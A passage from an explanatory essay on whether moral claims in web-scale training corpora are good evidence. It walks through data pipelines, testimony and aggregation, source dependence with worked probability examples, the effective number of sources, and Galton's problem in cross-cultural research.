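# Copied, correlated and unrepresentative sources in web-scale moral text

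## Web text as moral evidence

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how text continues. It learns mostly from a web corpus, a large body of text that developers collect by automatic crawling, then filter and mix. Much of that text concerns right and wrong. When someone asks a model whether it is acceptable to break a promise, the answer draws on patterns in what people have put online. If many passages make the same moral claim, is that a reason to believe it, or at least to think that many people do?

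The corpus matters here because a model's moral representations seem to form early. Developers first train a model on the corpus (pretraining), then shape its answers in a shorter stage (post-training). *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal representations before and after post-training, using categories from moral psychology such as care and fairness. After pretraining alone, the representations already distinguished moral language from talk of ordinary social norms. Post-training rearranged this existing structure. The finding doesn't show which pages produced the structure or whether it leads to good answers, but it is enough reason to examine the pages in the corpus.

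### How a page becomes training text

Open research usually starts from Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the public web and publishes the results in snapshots. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl has collected more than 250 billion pages since 2007. The crawler finds pages by address and doesn't track who wrote them. If it visits the same page in two different months, it saves two documents.

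*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the next steps in unusual detail. Its developers started with 104 snapshots, ending in December 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Extraction software removed each page's code and layout and kept the text. Simple rules then discarded pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, internal repetition or spam phrases. A language classifier kept only documents that contained English, so an essay on filial duty in Tamil would be removed regardless of its merits. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained. In Dolma, an earlier corpus of English text, the language filter alone removed 61.7% of the data by size.

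After filtering the web documents, the Olmo developers deduplicated them. A copy is a passage that derives from an earlier one, whether word for word, edited or reworded. A copy cluster is a set of passages that a detector links as copies of one another, and deduplication keeps only one or a few passages from each cluster. The developers used methods ranging from exact matching to estimates of overlap, and removed three quarters of the filtered documents as repeats of others in the pool, leaving 9.7 billion.

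They then scored the remaining pages for quality, using a classifier that rewards resemblance to a set of chosen examples, including chatbot conversations and simple explanations of difficult subjects. They were following an earlier filter, whose reference text *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes as mostly conversations with GPT-4. A sermon or a folk tale could easily score badly on such a test for reasons unrelated to its moral content. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because they consider the selection criteria inherently ideological. There is also evidence that much of these filters' effect comes from changing the mix of subject matter. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, and found that one popular filter, which favours educational pages, shifts the balance among them. Copying that shift alone, without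 scoring individual pages, recovered up to 84% of the filter's benefit on tests.

In the last step, mixing, developers decide how often each kind of text appears in training. For *Olmo 3*, they trained many small models on different blends, fitted formulas that predict test results from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted results. The tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and question answering. The developers did not aim for a fair balance of moral opinion, and there is no reason to expect this method to produce one. The chosen blend sharply raised the share of science and software pages. Having already removed repetition that came from the web, the developers then repeated the best-scoring text up to seven times. Their published example curve drops the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times.

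About one in eighty of the documents that entered the pipeline contributed text to the final mix, 76.1% of which came from web pages. Other developers use much the same methods. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) lists filters, deduplication, optimized source weights and deliberate extra exposure for "verified, high-value data". The order of the steps varies, and Dolma's builders removed repeated paragraphs before they applied any quality rules. They also avoided quality classifiers on principle. Outsiders cannot check how most commercial models' data was prepared because, as Soldaini and colleagues complain, the models' makers rarely describe it.

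### What moral text covers

Moral text here means any passage that states or implies how people ought to act, or that judges conduct or character. Examples include an advice columnist telling a reader that she owes her estranged father nothing, a scriptural commandment that children honour their parents, and strangers on a forum voting on who was in the wrong at a family dinner. The definition also covers philosophical essays, news reports of a politician's appeal to duty, and novels in which a neglectful son suffers misfortune.

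These genres carry moral claims in different ways. A columnist asserts a claim, a journalist reports someone else's, and a novelist may give a character a view that the novelist finds repellent. So a passage can contain a moral claim that its author never made. Researchers who need a sharper boundary usually draw a narrower one. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which draws on several genres, defines a moralization as a span of text that links moral values, a demand and the people involved. Its compilers searched for words from a dictionary of moral terms and then had annotators examine the hits. This method suits speeches and opinion pieces, but it will tend to miss novels that convey a moral point through plot without using moral words.

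*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) provides some direct evidence of which web pages share wording with a model's moral answers. The study searched OLMo 2's training data for phrases from the model's 26,382 English answers to moral test questions. More than 90% of the matched documents came from a single web-crawl dataset. The most frequent were a textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management, a debate-site page about utilitarianism and a Christian pastor's blog, with an essay from the discussion forum LessWrong a little further down. None of these is a canonical work of moral philosophy. The matches are also weak evidence that the pages influenced the model's judgments. Only about 3.1% of the words in the answers overlapped with the matched text, and nearly all of that overlap was in the reasoning and explanation around the verdict. The study also warns that a shared phrase does not establish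 that a page caused a judgment.

### Testimony and aggregation

Someone who treats such a corpus as a moral authority might have either of two arguments in mind.

One argument for treating web text as moral evidence appeals to testimonial justification, the support a belief gets from someone's having said it. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine rests on this. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the main positions on what it requires. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is an undefeated reason to doubt it. Reductionists object that this would seem to let a hearer simply believe a random blogger on an arbitrary website, which looks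 gullible. In a web corpus, such sources are close to the norm. Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can settle a moral question on another person's word at all. On either view of testimony, the reliability of particular speakers matters, and adding more unreliable speakers does not make any of them reliable.

The other argument appeals to aggregative justification, which comes from combining many people's statements. It has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, agreement is evidence of what is right, because a verdict is more likely to be correct if many people have thought about the question and reached it. This holds only to the extent that each new verdict adds something the others did not contain. In the second, agreement is a fair count of views. If the answer in 70% of the passages on a question is no, then about 70% of people think the answer is no. The count can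 be fair even if the majority is wrong or unreasonable, but only if the corpus samples people evenly.

Moral text can be good evidence about a moral question without being good evidence of what a population believes, and the reverse is also possible. Twelve careful people from twelve different traditions may provide decent evidence about a moral question while being useless as an opinion poll. If everyone in a country learned the answer from one schoolbook, a perfect census would count their opinions accurately but might be little better as evidence about the answer than the schoolbook itself.

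The difference between describing moral views and issuing moral judgments became a public dispute in 2021, over a system called Delphi that gave moral verdicts on everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explained that Delphi learned by aggregating the statistically dominant behaviours in its data. The paper called the system's aims primarily descriptive, meaning that it was to capture facts such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", though it made some allowance for counteracting expected social bias. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that even a diverse and representative sample of judgments would be useful at most for description, whereas a machine that issues moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. It added that a description of people's views ought to include their conflicts, and that averaging conflicting views does not produce an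 ethics. The critics seem right about the form of the output, because the verdicts leave out the words "people think" and present a summary of opinions as a moral answer. A model trained on a web corpus can do the same with weaker evidence of what people think, since nobody chose the writers or asked them all the same question.

### Passages, sources and people

Counting agreement in a corpus can mean counting passages, sources or people. The frequency of a statement is the number of passages that contain it. Its sources are the people or groups whose own thinking or experience produced it, not the pages where it appears. The number of people who hold the view includes those who never wrote it down.

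Counting pages can overstate the number of sources. An essay on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and morality is among the pages that *One Model, Many Morals* matched most often. It appears at two web addresses, with 7,280 matches at each. The pastor's blog appears three times: as a single post, as the archive page for that month, and as a page that gathers his writings on ethics. The post and the monthly archive also have identical counts (8,159). Pages with identical counts probably carry the same text. Treating each of the five pages as a separate source would therefore give a count of five when there are only two sources.

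The same mistake can happen with whole corpora. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a method that combines public corpora and treats a document's presence in several of them as a sign of quality. It counts each corpus as an independent source, while noting that such corpora "tend to be web-crawl derivatives". This may be harmless for choosing clean text, because the method measures agreement among filters. But a page that passed three filters still has one author, so its three appearances are not evidence that three people endorse what it says.

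The number of people who hold a view can be well above the number of sources for it, or below it. People who repost an essay often agree with it, so copies may carry some information about how widely a view appeals. Copies made by a crawler or a site template carry much less. A source may also represent no one who holds the view, as when someone is paid to write a page and believes none of it. Names would help distinguish these cases, but Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that information about authors is often unavailable in crawled text. The pipeline gives only the frequency of a view, altered by its own filters and repetitions, and not the number of sources needed to treat agreement as evidence or the number of holders needed for a fair count.

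Four defects widen these gaps. Copying makes a statement more frequent without adding a source. Common descent means that people who write separately may still have taken their view from the same scripture, school or tradition. Selection skew means that the people whose text is in the corpus differ from the people it is supposed to represent. For instance, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled from one widely used corpus. Fabricated or coordinated voices are pages that one operator or one model produces but that look like the work of many people.

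### An invented example

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages on whether adult children must support their elderly parents, and someone has traced the source of each one. No real corpus comes with such a record, and the numbers are invented. The example concerns counting, not which answer is right.

| Answer | How the passages arose | Passages | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Copies of 4 originals | 400 | 4 |
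| No | Pages written by one model | 200 | 1 at most |
| No | Written separately | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | Copies of 3 originals | 60 | 3 |
| Yes | Written separately | 240 | 240 |

The rows for copies include the originals. "Written separately" means only that nobody copied the passage from another in the set. Its author may still have grown up with the same teaching as other authors in the set.

"No" leads "yes" by 700 to 300 by frequency, but counting only separate origins gives "no" at most 105 and "yes" 243. This turns a 70% majority for "no" into a majority of about 70% for "yes". The entry for the model is generous, since it is doubtful that a model counts as a source at all, but leaving it out barely changes the result.

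Readers cannot work out from the table how many people hold each view. The 400 copied passages might come from 400 people who each found an essay persuasive and posted it, or from one company that fills empty websites with whatever text it can find. The 200 model-written pages might come from 200 publishers who agree with them, or from one who never read them. The table also omits adults who are supporting a parent, or declining to, and have never written about it online.

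## When another agreeing voice adds support

Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, asks when an extra opinion should count. In the paper's example, a student stuck on a true-or-false question in a logic exam looks at the answers of three classmates known to be about equally good at logic. Anna has written "false", while Beth and Chad have written "true". If everyone worked alone, the student should go with "true", since two reliable people outnumber one. But if the student saw Chad copy Beth, Chad's answer seems to add nothing, which leaves one opinion on each side.

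Counting 400 copied passages as four in the invented example about elderly parents relied on the same judgment. Barnett calls this the received view. The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have rejected it, and they are partly right.

### From agreement to odds

The received view rests on conditional independence. Two sources are conditionally independent if, given whether a claim is true, learning one source's verdict does not change the probability of the other's. Such sources can still agree most of the time. Two students who work alone and each get five in six true-or-false questions right will agree on about 72% of them, because both are usually right. Conditional independence rules out any agreement beyond that. If it holds for Beth and Chad, learning that Beth got a question right does not change the probability that Chad did.

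Suppose that each source is right with probability p, whether the claim is true or false, and that a reader starts with even odds on the claim. A source endorses the claim with probability p if it is true and 1 − p if it is false, so one endorsement moves the odds to p/(1 − p) to 1. When k independent sources all endorse the claim, their probabilities multiply. The chance of k endorsements is p^k if the claim is true and (1 − p)^k if it is false, so the odds in its favour become:

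(p/(1 − p))^k to 1

With p = 5/6, one source gives odds of 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. Two independent sources give 25 to 1, or about 96%, and three give 125 to 1.

The multiplication no longer works if Chad blindly copies Beth. Once she endorses the claim, he is certain to endorse it too, whether or not it is true. The chance that both endorse it is still p if it is true and 1 − p if it is false. The odds therefore stay at 5 to 1, and they would stay there even if a thousand more students copied her.

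An independent voice on the other side divides the odds by the same factor, so when sources are equally accurate, only the difference in number between the two sides matters. In the exam, Anna's "false" cancels Beth's "true". That leaves even odds if Chad copied, and 5 to 1 for "true" if he worked alone.

Even when sources are only slightly better than chance, treating copies as independent can reverse a reader's conclusion. If each independent voice in the 1,000 invented passages about elderly parents is right 51% of the time, a reader who treats every passage as independent sees a margin of 400 for "no" and calculates odds of about 8.9 million to 1 in its favour. Counting only separate origins gives a margin of 138 for "yes" and odds of about 250 to 1 in favour of "yes". Those odds are probably too high as well, since people who write separately are not always conditionally independent.

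All of this assumes that p is above one half. If people tend to get a question wrong, perhaps because of an old prejudice, each additional independent person who endorses a claim makes it less likely to be true. At p = 0.4, a claim that ten independent people endorse has odds of about 1 to 58 of being true.

### Whether numbers count without independence

The philosophers Adam Elga and Thomas Kelly take opposite sides on whether people should soften their views when an equally competent person disagrees, but both give less weight to opinions that are not independent. Barnett quotes Elga as calling it "completely uncontroversial" that an additional opinion should move someone only to the extent that it is independent of opinions already considered. Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He gives the example that higher birth rates among a religion's followers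 would not strengthen the intellectual case for the religion.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues for this view with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He argues that their agreement should not make the guru's opinion more credible to a newcomer. Likewise, he argues, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no support if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

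*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, sets out Goldman's calculation. The newcomer takes the probability that the guru and a follower both endorse a claim if it is true, and divides it by the probability that they both endorse it if it is false. This ratio is the product of two others. The first is the same ratio for the guru alone. The second is the probability that the follower endorses the claim, given that the guru has, if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if it is false. A blind follower endorses whatever the guru endorses, so both probabilities are 1, the second ratio is 1, and the follower adds no support. A follower adds support only if they are more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. This takes some ability to tell the two cases apart, but not full independence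 from the guru.

Coady objected in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt explain the objection, Goldman holds the probabilities constant, although a follower's trust may give the hearer new information. People who repeat a weather forecaster's predictions may know little about weather but still judge forecasters well. If several sensible people rely on the same forecaster, a newcomer to the town has more reason to rely on her too.

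Lackey made a related argument in 2013, using a distinction that applies directly to people who repost essays. A person relies on a source autonomously if she assesses its reliability, watches for signs that it is wrong, and compares its claims with what she already believes. A person who parrots a source does none of this. Lackey argued that autonomous agreement adds support even when the belief rests entirely on someone else's word. She accepted that parroted agreement adds nothing, but attributed this to the irrationality of people who parrot, who are therefore not the original thinker's equals. Her explanation needs no special principle about dependence.

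Coady and Lackey are right that a copier's judgment of the source can be evidence, but there is a limit to how much it can support the answer. Suppose the student thinks Beth is equally likely to be a strong logician, right five times in six, or a guesser. Her answer then has a 67% chance of being right. Chad checks her past marks before deciding whether to copy her, and he judges her ability correctly four times in five. If he copies her, the chance that she is a strong logician rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that her answer is right rises to 77%. If a hundred classmates each check her marks separately, judge as well as Chad does, and copy her, the chance that her answer is right approaches 83%, which is her accuracy if she is strong. More copiers cannot raise it above that, though agreement among people who solved the problem independently could.

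Barnett accepts that vetting can matter, but he doesn't think it makes completely dependent opinions count as extra evidence. If the student doesn't know how Chad will assess Beth, Chad might write something else, so his opinion is not completely dependent on hers. If the student already knows that Chad checked Beth's record and approved of it, the copying adds no further support. Barnett imagines that Chad falls ill and misses the exam, and points out that his good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as much as if he had copied it. The same reply works against Coady. The newcomer learns something by discovering that sensible people trust the forecaster, but after that, hearing each of them repeat Tuesday's forecast is no further evidence of rain.

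Barnett's reply to Lackey about parrots depends on what makes two people equals. For Lackey, equals have the same evidence and reason about it equally well, while for Elga they are equally likely to be right. A student who parrots an excellent logician is as accurate as she is, so the two are equals in Elga's sense. Something about the student's dependence on the logician then has to explain why the student's answer adds no support.

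Barnett also offers a case in which nobody parrots anyone else. Dawn can tell a chick's sex from its head movements, with 90% reliability. Millions of other people use a different method, based on the way the bird walks, which is also 90% reliable. All of them have equally good evidence for their method, and nobody ever misapplies either one. Dawn judges a passing chick female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows all this should be split evenly between the two answers. Without Dawn's judgment, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chick is male, exactly as if only one person had used the second method. This holds even if the millions have never met and each discovered the method alone. The case seems decisive against the idea that rational, equally placed people always add weight by agreeing. It also refutes Lackey's rejection of any dependence principle, though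 it is compatible with her insight about vetting.

Vetting is harder in ethics than in the exam example. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes Sarah McGrath's observation that people can identify experts most easily when they have an independent check on who gets things right, and that no such check exists for moral expertise. Chad can look at Beth's marks, but someone deciding whether to repost an essay about filial duty will mostly compare it with what they already believe. Lackey also points out that a person raised among white supremacists may well still accept the group's teachings after careful reflection, since the group supplied the beliefs that guide her reflection. Her endorsement adds little support, because an observer who knew how she grew up could have predicted it.

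### Predictable agreement

Barnett's own account defines dependence in terms of prediction. Person A's opinion is completely dependent on person B's if an observer who knew B's opinion, and set aside what A actually concluded, could rationally have been certain of A's. It doesn't matter whether either person caused the other's belief. The millions of people who watch how chicks walk have completely dependent opinions in this sense, although none of them copied anyone.

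Suppose Dawn now polls Anna, Beth and Chad, who work independently and are each right five times in six, and she adopts the majority's answer. No single friend's answer is enough to predict hers. She is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of them, so an observer who can see only one of the four answers should choose hers. But an observer who has already seen the three friends' answers learns nothing from Dawn's. Barnett therefore extends the definition of complete dependence to cover dependence on a group.

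In his case of noisy copying, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. His answer isn't fully predictable, and it is right 72% of the time. But it adds nothing for anyone who has seen Beth's, because it reveals only whether he rolled a six. Someone who has seen only Chad's answer does learn from Beth's. Chad's answer alone has odds of 2.6 to 1 of being right, and finding that Beth's agrees raises them to 5 to 1. Similarly, a garbled paraphrase of an essay adds nothing for a reader who has the original, though finding the original can help a reader who has only the paraphrase.

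Barnett explains noisy copying as a mixture of two defects, dependence on an opinion already known and dependence on a die that has no bearing on the question. Goldman's second factor gives a simpler explanation. It is whether, given what the hearer already knows, the person was more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. This is not so for the noisy copier, the blind copier or the pollster. A completely predictable extra opinion is worthless, but so are some that are not completely predictable.

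The same question applies when people agree because an argument persuaded them, which is probably a common reason for reposting a moral essay. Barnett asks how likely Chad was to accept Beth's argument if it was good, and how likely if it was bad. If he accepts 90% of her good arguments and 30% of her bad ones, his agreement triples the odds that this one is good. If she is so charming that he accepts 90% of both, his agreement doesn't change the odds. These rates are hard to estimate from a web corpus because readers who found the essay unconvincing rarely say so online. How much 500 reposts support the argument depends on whether 600 people read the essay or two million did.

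Barnett adds that, strictly speaking, dependence is a property of opinions rather than people. Chad may copy Beth's opinion when she is confident and form his other opinions himself. Likewise, a blogger can repeat a preacher's words on divorce and then write from experience about caring for a dying parent. Treating the whole blog as a copy would ignore the independent support from the second passage.

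### Shared evidence, conferring and shared background

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three ways sources can depend on each other. Two doctors who give the same diagnosis may have looked at the same test results (shared evidence). One may have told the other what to expect (direct conferring). Or they may have had similar training, which affects how each of them reads any result (shared background). All three can produce the same pattern of agreement, but they call for different responses to new information. If the laboratory mixed up the samples, doctors who relied on the same result both lose their evidence. Doctors who had only trained together and ordered separate tests might still have one good result.

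In their example of shared evidence, a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that one is coming. In one version they have seen separate weather reports, and in the other they have seen the same one. A weather report is right 80% of the time. The published figures follow if each friend also correctly passes on the report's prediction 80% of the time.

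After Alex speaks, the listener's confidence rises from 50% to 68% in both versions. If there is a storm, Alex announces one when the report is right and he relays it correctly (0.8 × 0.8) or when both go wrong and the errors cancel (0.2 × 0.2), for a total chance of 0.68. If there is no storm, the chance that he announces one is 0.32.

If Jessie agrees on the basis of a separate report, the listener multiplies the same figures again, and comparing 0.68² with 0.32² gives an 82% chance of a storm. If both friends saw the same report, the listener has to consider what that report predicted. When a storm is coming, the report is right with probability 0.8, in which case both friends relay it correctly with probability 0.64. It is wrong with probability 0.2, in which case both mistakenly announce a storm with probability 0.04. The probability that both announce a storm is therefore 0.8 × 0.64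 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. The same calculation for a day without a storm gives 0.16, and comparing 0.52 with 0.16 gives a 76% chance of a storm.

Jessie's agreement therefore adds support for a storm even when she has no new evidence about the weather, because it makes the listener surer of what the report predicted. The listener's confidence that the report forecast a storm rises from 80% after Alex speaks to 94% after Jessie does. But the report is only 80% reliable, which limits how sure the listener can be of a storm, however many friends agree.

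| Friends who announce a storm | Separate reports | Same report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 91% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |

Two people who remember the same lost sermon can help establish what the preacher said, and ten can settle it, but their agreement doesn't make the preacher any more reliable. The calculation also assumes that the listener hears from each friend directly, not through someone who combines their reports.

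How much support a second person's agreement adds depends on what they do with the first person's answer. Barnett considers a version of the exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer and then checks it, with a 50% chance of correcting any mistake. Assume that he never spoils a correct answer. If Beth is right, which has a probability of 5/6, the two will agree. If she is wrong, they agree only when Chad misses the mistake, so the probability that they agree on a wrong answer is 1/12. Their agreement therefore gives odds of 10 to 1 that the answer is right, compared with 5 to 1 for blind copying and 25 to 1 for two people who worked alone. If the student knows that Chad never changes an answer, the odds are again 5 to 1. Similarly, an editor who republishes an article without changing its text adds support only if she corrects mistakes in the articles she republishes, rather than just adjusting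 their layout.

To illustrate shared background, Barnett imagines that the students have a teacher who explains some topics well and others confusingly. Neither student copies, but they tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Suppose both always answer correctly on the well-taught half of the course and are right two times in three on the rest. Each is then right five times in six overall, as before. They are both right on 13 questions in 18 and both wrong on one in 18, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 13 to 1, about half the odds for independent students.

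Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, model this kind of dependence as a common influence on each source's reliability. Sources can still differ in reliability, but a shared influence, such as a good or bad school, raises or lowers it for all of them. If a patient learns that several doctors who agree on her diagnosis took the same poor course, she should trust each doctor less and be less confident in the diagnosis. The model extends naturally to people raised in the same moral tradition, although people disagree about which traditions make moral judgment less reliable.

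### When dependent reports are worth more

Dependence can also increase the value of agreement, although it reduced that value or left it unchanged in all of the cases above. Barnett describes two contrarians who look for chances to disagree. Each is right five times in six. They agree on two-thirds of questions and are always right when they do, because they never make the same mistake. They disagree on the remaining third, and each is right on half of those. Real people are unlikely to fit this pattern exactly, but two people with complementary strengths might come close, such as a nurse and a lawyer judging whether a hospital treated a patient fairly, if each tends to catch what the other misses. Their agreement can then be worth more than the 25 to 1 that two independent people of the same accuracy would provide.

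Repetition from one source can also add support when the source's reliability is in doubt. Pilditch and colleagues discuss a result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who showed that repeating a test with the same device can sometimes support a hypothesis more than using a second device. Suppose a kit that tests water for lead has a 30% chance of working perfectly and otherwise turns red at random one time in five. Starting from even odds, two red results from one kit give odds of about 11.7 to 1 that the water contains lead, while one red result from each of two such kits gives about 9.9 to 1. A faulty kit would seldom turn red twice, so the second red result makes it more likely that the kit works. If a faulty kit turned red half the time, two red results would be weaker evidence that the kit works, and two kits would give higher odds of lead (3.4 to 1) than one kit used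 twice (2.7 to 1).

Another agreeing voice adds support only if it acts as a fresh test that could have come out differently. Looking at a photograph of a red test strip is not a second test, and neither is crawling the same web page in another month. A writer who reconsiders a moral question after ten years and reaches the same conclusion does seem to provide something like a second test, though it would be hard to say how much support it adds.

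Conferring can also be an advantage, and Pilditch and colleagues note that the advantage depends on whether the sources agree, disagree, or have not all reported yet. If the student can see only one paper, Dawn's polled answer gives odds of 12.5 to 1, while an answer from someone who worked alone gives 5 to 1. Disagreement can be even more informative. If Chad checks Beth's answer and changes it only when he has found a real mistake, his changed answer settles the question. If the two had worked alone and disagreed, the student would be back at even odds. Ignoring everything written by people who have read each other would therefore discard useful evidence, since philosophers and judges read their opponents' arguments partly to find mistakes.

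### The effective number of sources

Nobody can trace every link among thousands of writers, but the average correlation r between their errors roughly summarizes their dependence. We can use r to estimate the effective number of sources, which is how many fully independent sources would carry the same information as these writers.

Suppose n people each estimate how wrong a certain broken promise was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose for the sake of the calculation that there is a right answer. Each person's estimate is off by an error with variance s², a measure of how widely such errors spread. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the variance to s²/n. If they are correlated, shared errors survive the averaging. The variance of the average includes n terms for the individual errors and n(n − 1) terms for pairs of people, and together they give:

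(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and r = 0.05, the effective number is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. A correlation this small would be hard to notice between any two people. But 1,000 people form 999,000 ordered pairs, and their small correlations add up to far more than the 1,000 individual terms. As n grows with r fixed above zero, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

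| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

For the 348 separate origins in the invented example, r = 0.05 would give an effective number of about 19. The odds for "yes", which were 250 to 1 when every origin counted as independent, would fall to about 1.35 to 1. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the vote tally follows a bell curve. Even with every copy removed, the remaining majority might be very weak evidence.

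*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) appears more favorable to large groups. Using jury theorems, which are results about how likely a majority vote is to be right, it finds that when dependence remains moderate, even the lower limit on the majority's competence is above the competence of its average member. The two results are compatible, because a thousand people who are worth twenty independent ones can still be a better guide than one person, provided that they tend to be right in the first place.

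The formula assumes that everyone's errors have the same variance and that everyone gets equal weight. Correlations can differ between pairs of people, because only their average affects the variance of a plain average. For example, if 1,000 passages form ten clusters of 100 blind copies each, the average correlation is 99/999 and the formula correctly gives ten. But when the correlations are very uneven, a plain average may waste information. If one essay accounts for 901 of the passages and 99 other people wrote one each, there are 100 independent sources, but the formula gives about 1.2 because the essay gets about 90% of the weight. Counting the essay once would raise the effective number to 100.

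The ceiling of 1/r also holds only while r stays the same, as it does when the added people come from the same community. Adding people whose errors have little to do with that community's errors lowers r and raises the ceiling. The formula describes the spread of an average, so it gives only approximate odds on a yes-or-no question. For the two students with the uneven teacher, r is 0.2 and the effective number is 1.67. Raising 5 to that power gives odds of 14.6 to 1, while the exact odds were 13 to 1.

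The formula leaves out constant errors that everyone shares. If everyone overrates the wrongness of broken promises by exactly ten points on every question, the mistake does not vary, so it adds nothing to the correlation. The effective number could be in the thousands while the average remained ten points too high.

Finally, r has to be the correlation between errors, which can't be measured without an answer key, and raw agreement is a poor substitute. If half the statements in a test are true, the answers of two independent students who are each right five times in six have a correlation of about 0.44, although their errors are uncorrelated. Putting 0.44 into the formula would treat any number of such students as worth at most about two independent ones. Ethics has no agreed answer key, so a researcher who finds that people from two villages give the same answers cannot tell from the answers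 alone whether they are all perceptive or all had the same teacher.

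## Agreement that descends from shared traditions

In the invented example about elderly parents, 240 people wrote separately that adult children must support their parents. But suppose most of the 240 heard throughout childhood that they must honour their father and mother. Anyone who knew this could have predicted most of their answers, so those answers add little support for the claim.

Scripture is only one reason people who have never read each other may agree. Two writers in Taiwan may both have grown up with the *Twenty-Four Filial Exemplars*, a collection of stories about devoted children. A lawyer in Pennsylvania who writes that children should support poor parents may be thinking of a state law that descends from the English Poor Law of 1601. People may also agree because the same answer suits them. For example, parents who expect to need help have a reason to believe that children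 have a duty to provide it.

Software that looks for copies can't detect when writers agree because they share a tradition. Comparing wording misses the connection because the writers chose their own words, while comparing meaning also links them to people who reached the same answer independently. Telling these groups apart requires knowing how the authors came to their views, which most passages leave out. Some writers cite a commandment, but someone who absorbed it at the age of five may not know where the conviction came from.

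### Galton's problem

Anthropologists have faced the same difficulty with whole societies since the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor told the Anthropological Institute in London that he had compared marriage customs in about 350 societies and found that some tended to occur together. For example, husbands more often avoided their mothers-in-law where couples lived with the wife's family. Francis Galton objected at the meeting that the societies might not be separate cases. If several of them had inherited both customs from the same ancestors, or borrowed them from a neighbour, Tylor had counted one case several times.

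Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, give the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, Pacific nations more than 1,500 kilometres apart. Their languages and customs are similar because they go back to one Polynesian population over 1,000 years ago. A researcher who cited both nations as evidence that island life produces such customs would be treating one shared origin as two independent cases.

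One remedy is to choose societies that are only distantly related. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures. He and Douglas White then picked one culture from each group to form the 186-culture Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. This method excludes close relatives, but cultures from different groups may still have converted to the same religion or lived under the same empire. The method also discards most of the data, which makes real patterns harder to detect.

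The other remedy keeps all the societies and adjusts for how closely they are related. Claessens and colleagues did this for nations. They based geographical closeness on the distance between capitals, and shared ancestry on language. They joined the known language families into a single tree and measured how far back two languages' most recent common ancestor lies. If the longest path from a present-day language to the root has 20 steps, and the longest path to the common ancestor has 5, the languages' proximity is (20 − 5)/20, or 0.75. Languages that meet only at the root score 0.

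They then averaged these scores over the languages spoken in each pair of nations. If everyone in one nation speaks the first language, and 60% of people in the other speak the second while the rest speak an unrelated language, the two nations score 0.45. The statistical model accounts for the resemblance expected between nations with high scores, so a link between two variables counts only if it goes beyond that.

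Shared ancestry accounted for roughly half of the variation between nations in how traditional or secular people are, and roughly 80% of the variation in how far they put survival ahead of self-expression. Yet in a review of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values, only 8% contained any analysis that tried to control for this dependence between nations.

The team tested the effect of ignoring it by simulating data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other. A sound analysis should produce a false link in about 5% of such datasets. Without controls, the rate reached 36% when both variables strongly followed ancestry and 77% when both strongly followed geography. Controlling for each nation's language family lowered the ancestry rate only to 32%, because some languages within a family are much more closely related than others.

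The team also reanalysed twelve published links between national variables. For six of them, including two of the six that concerned cultural values, the new results were compatible with no link. This doesn't refute the original papers, because the team tested only a simple version of most of the links. Wolfer and Koplenig dispute the method. In *Leakage explains the apparent superiority of Bayesian random effect models*, they attribute the recommended models' success in the simulations to leakage, which generally means that a method under test had access to information it should not have had. Claessens and colleagues reply, in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, that the usual controls perform badly whether or not anyone can identify a better model. That seems right, and it is enough to cast doubt on studies that treat nations as separate cases.

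### Moral agreement around the world

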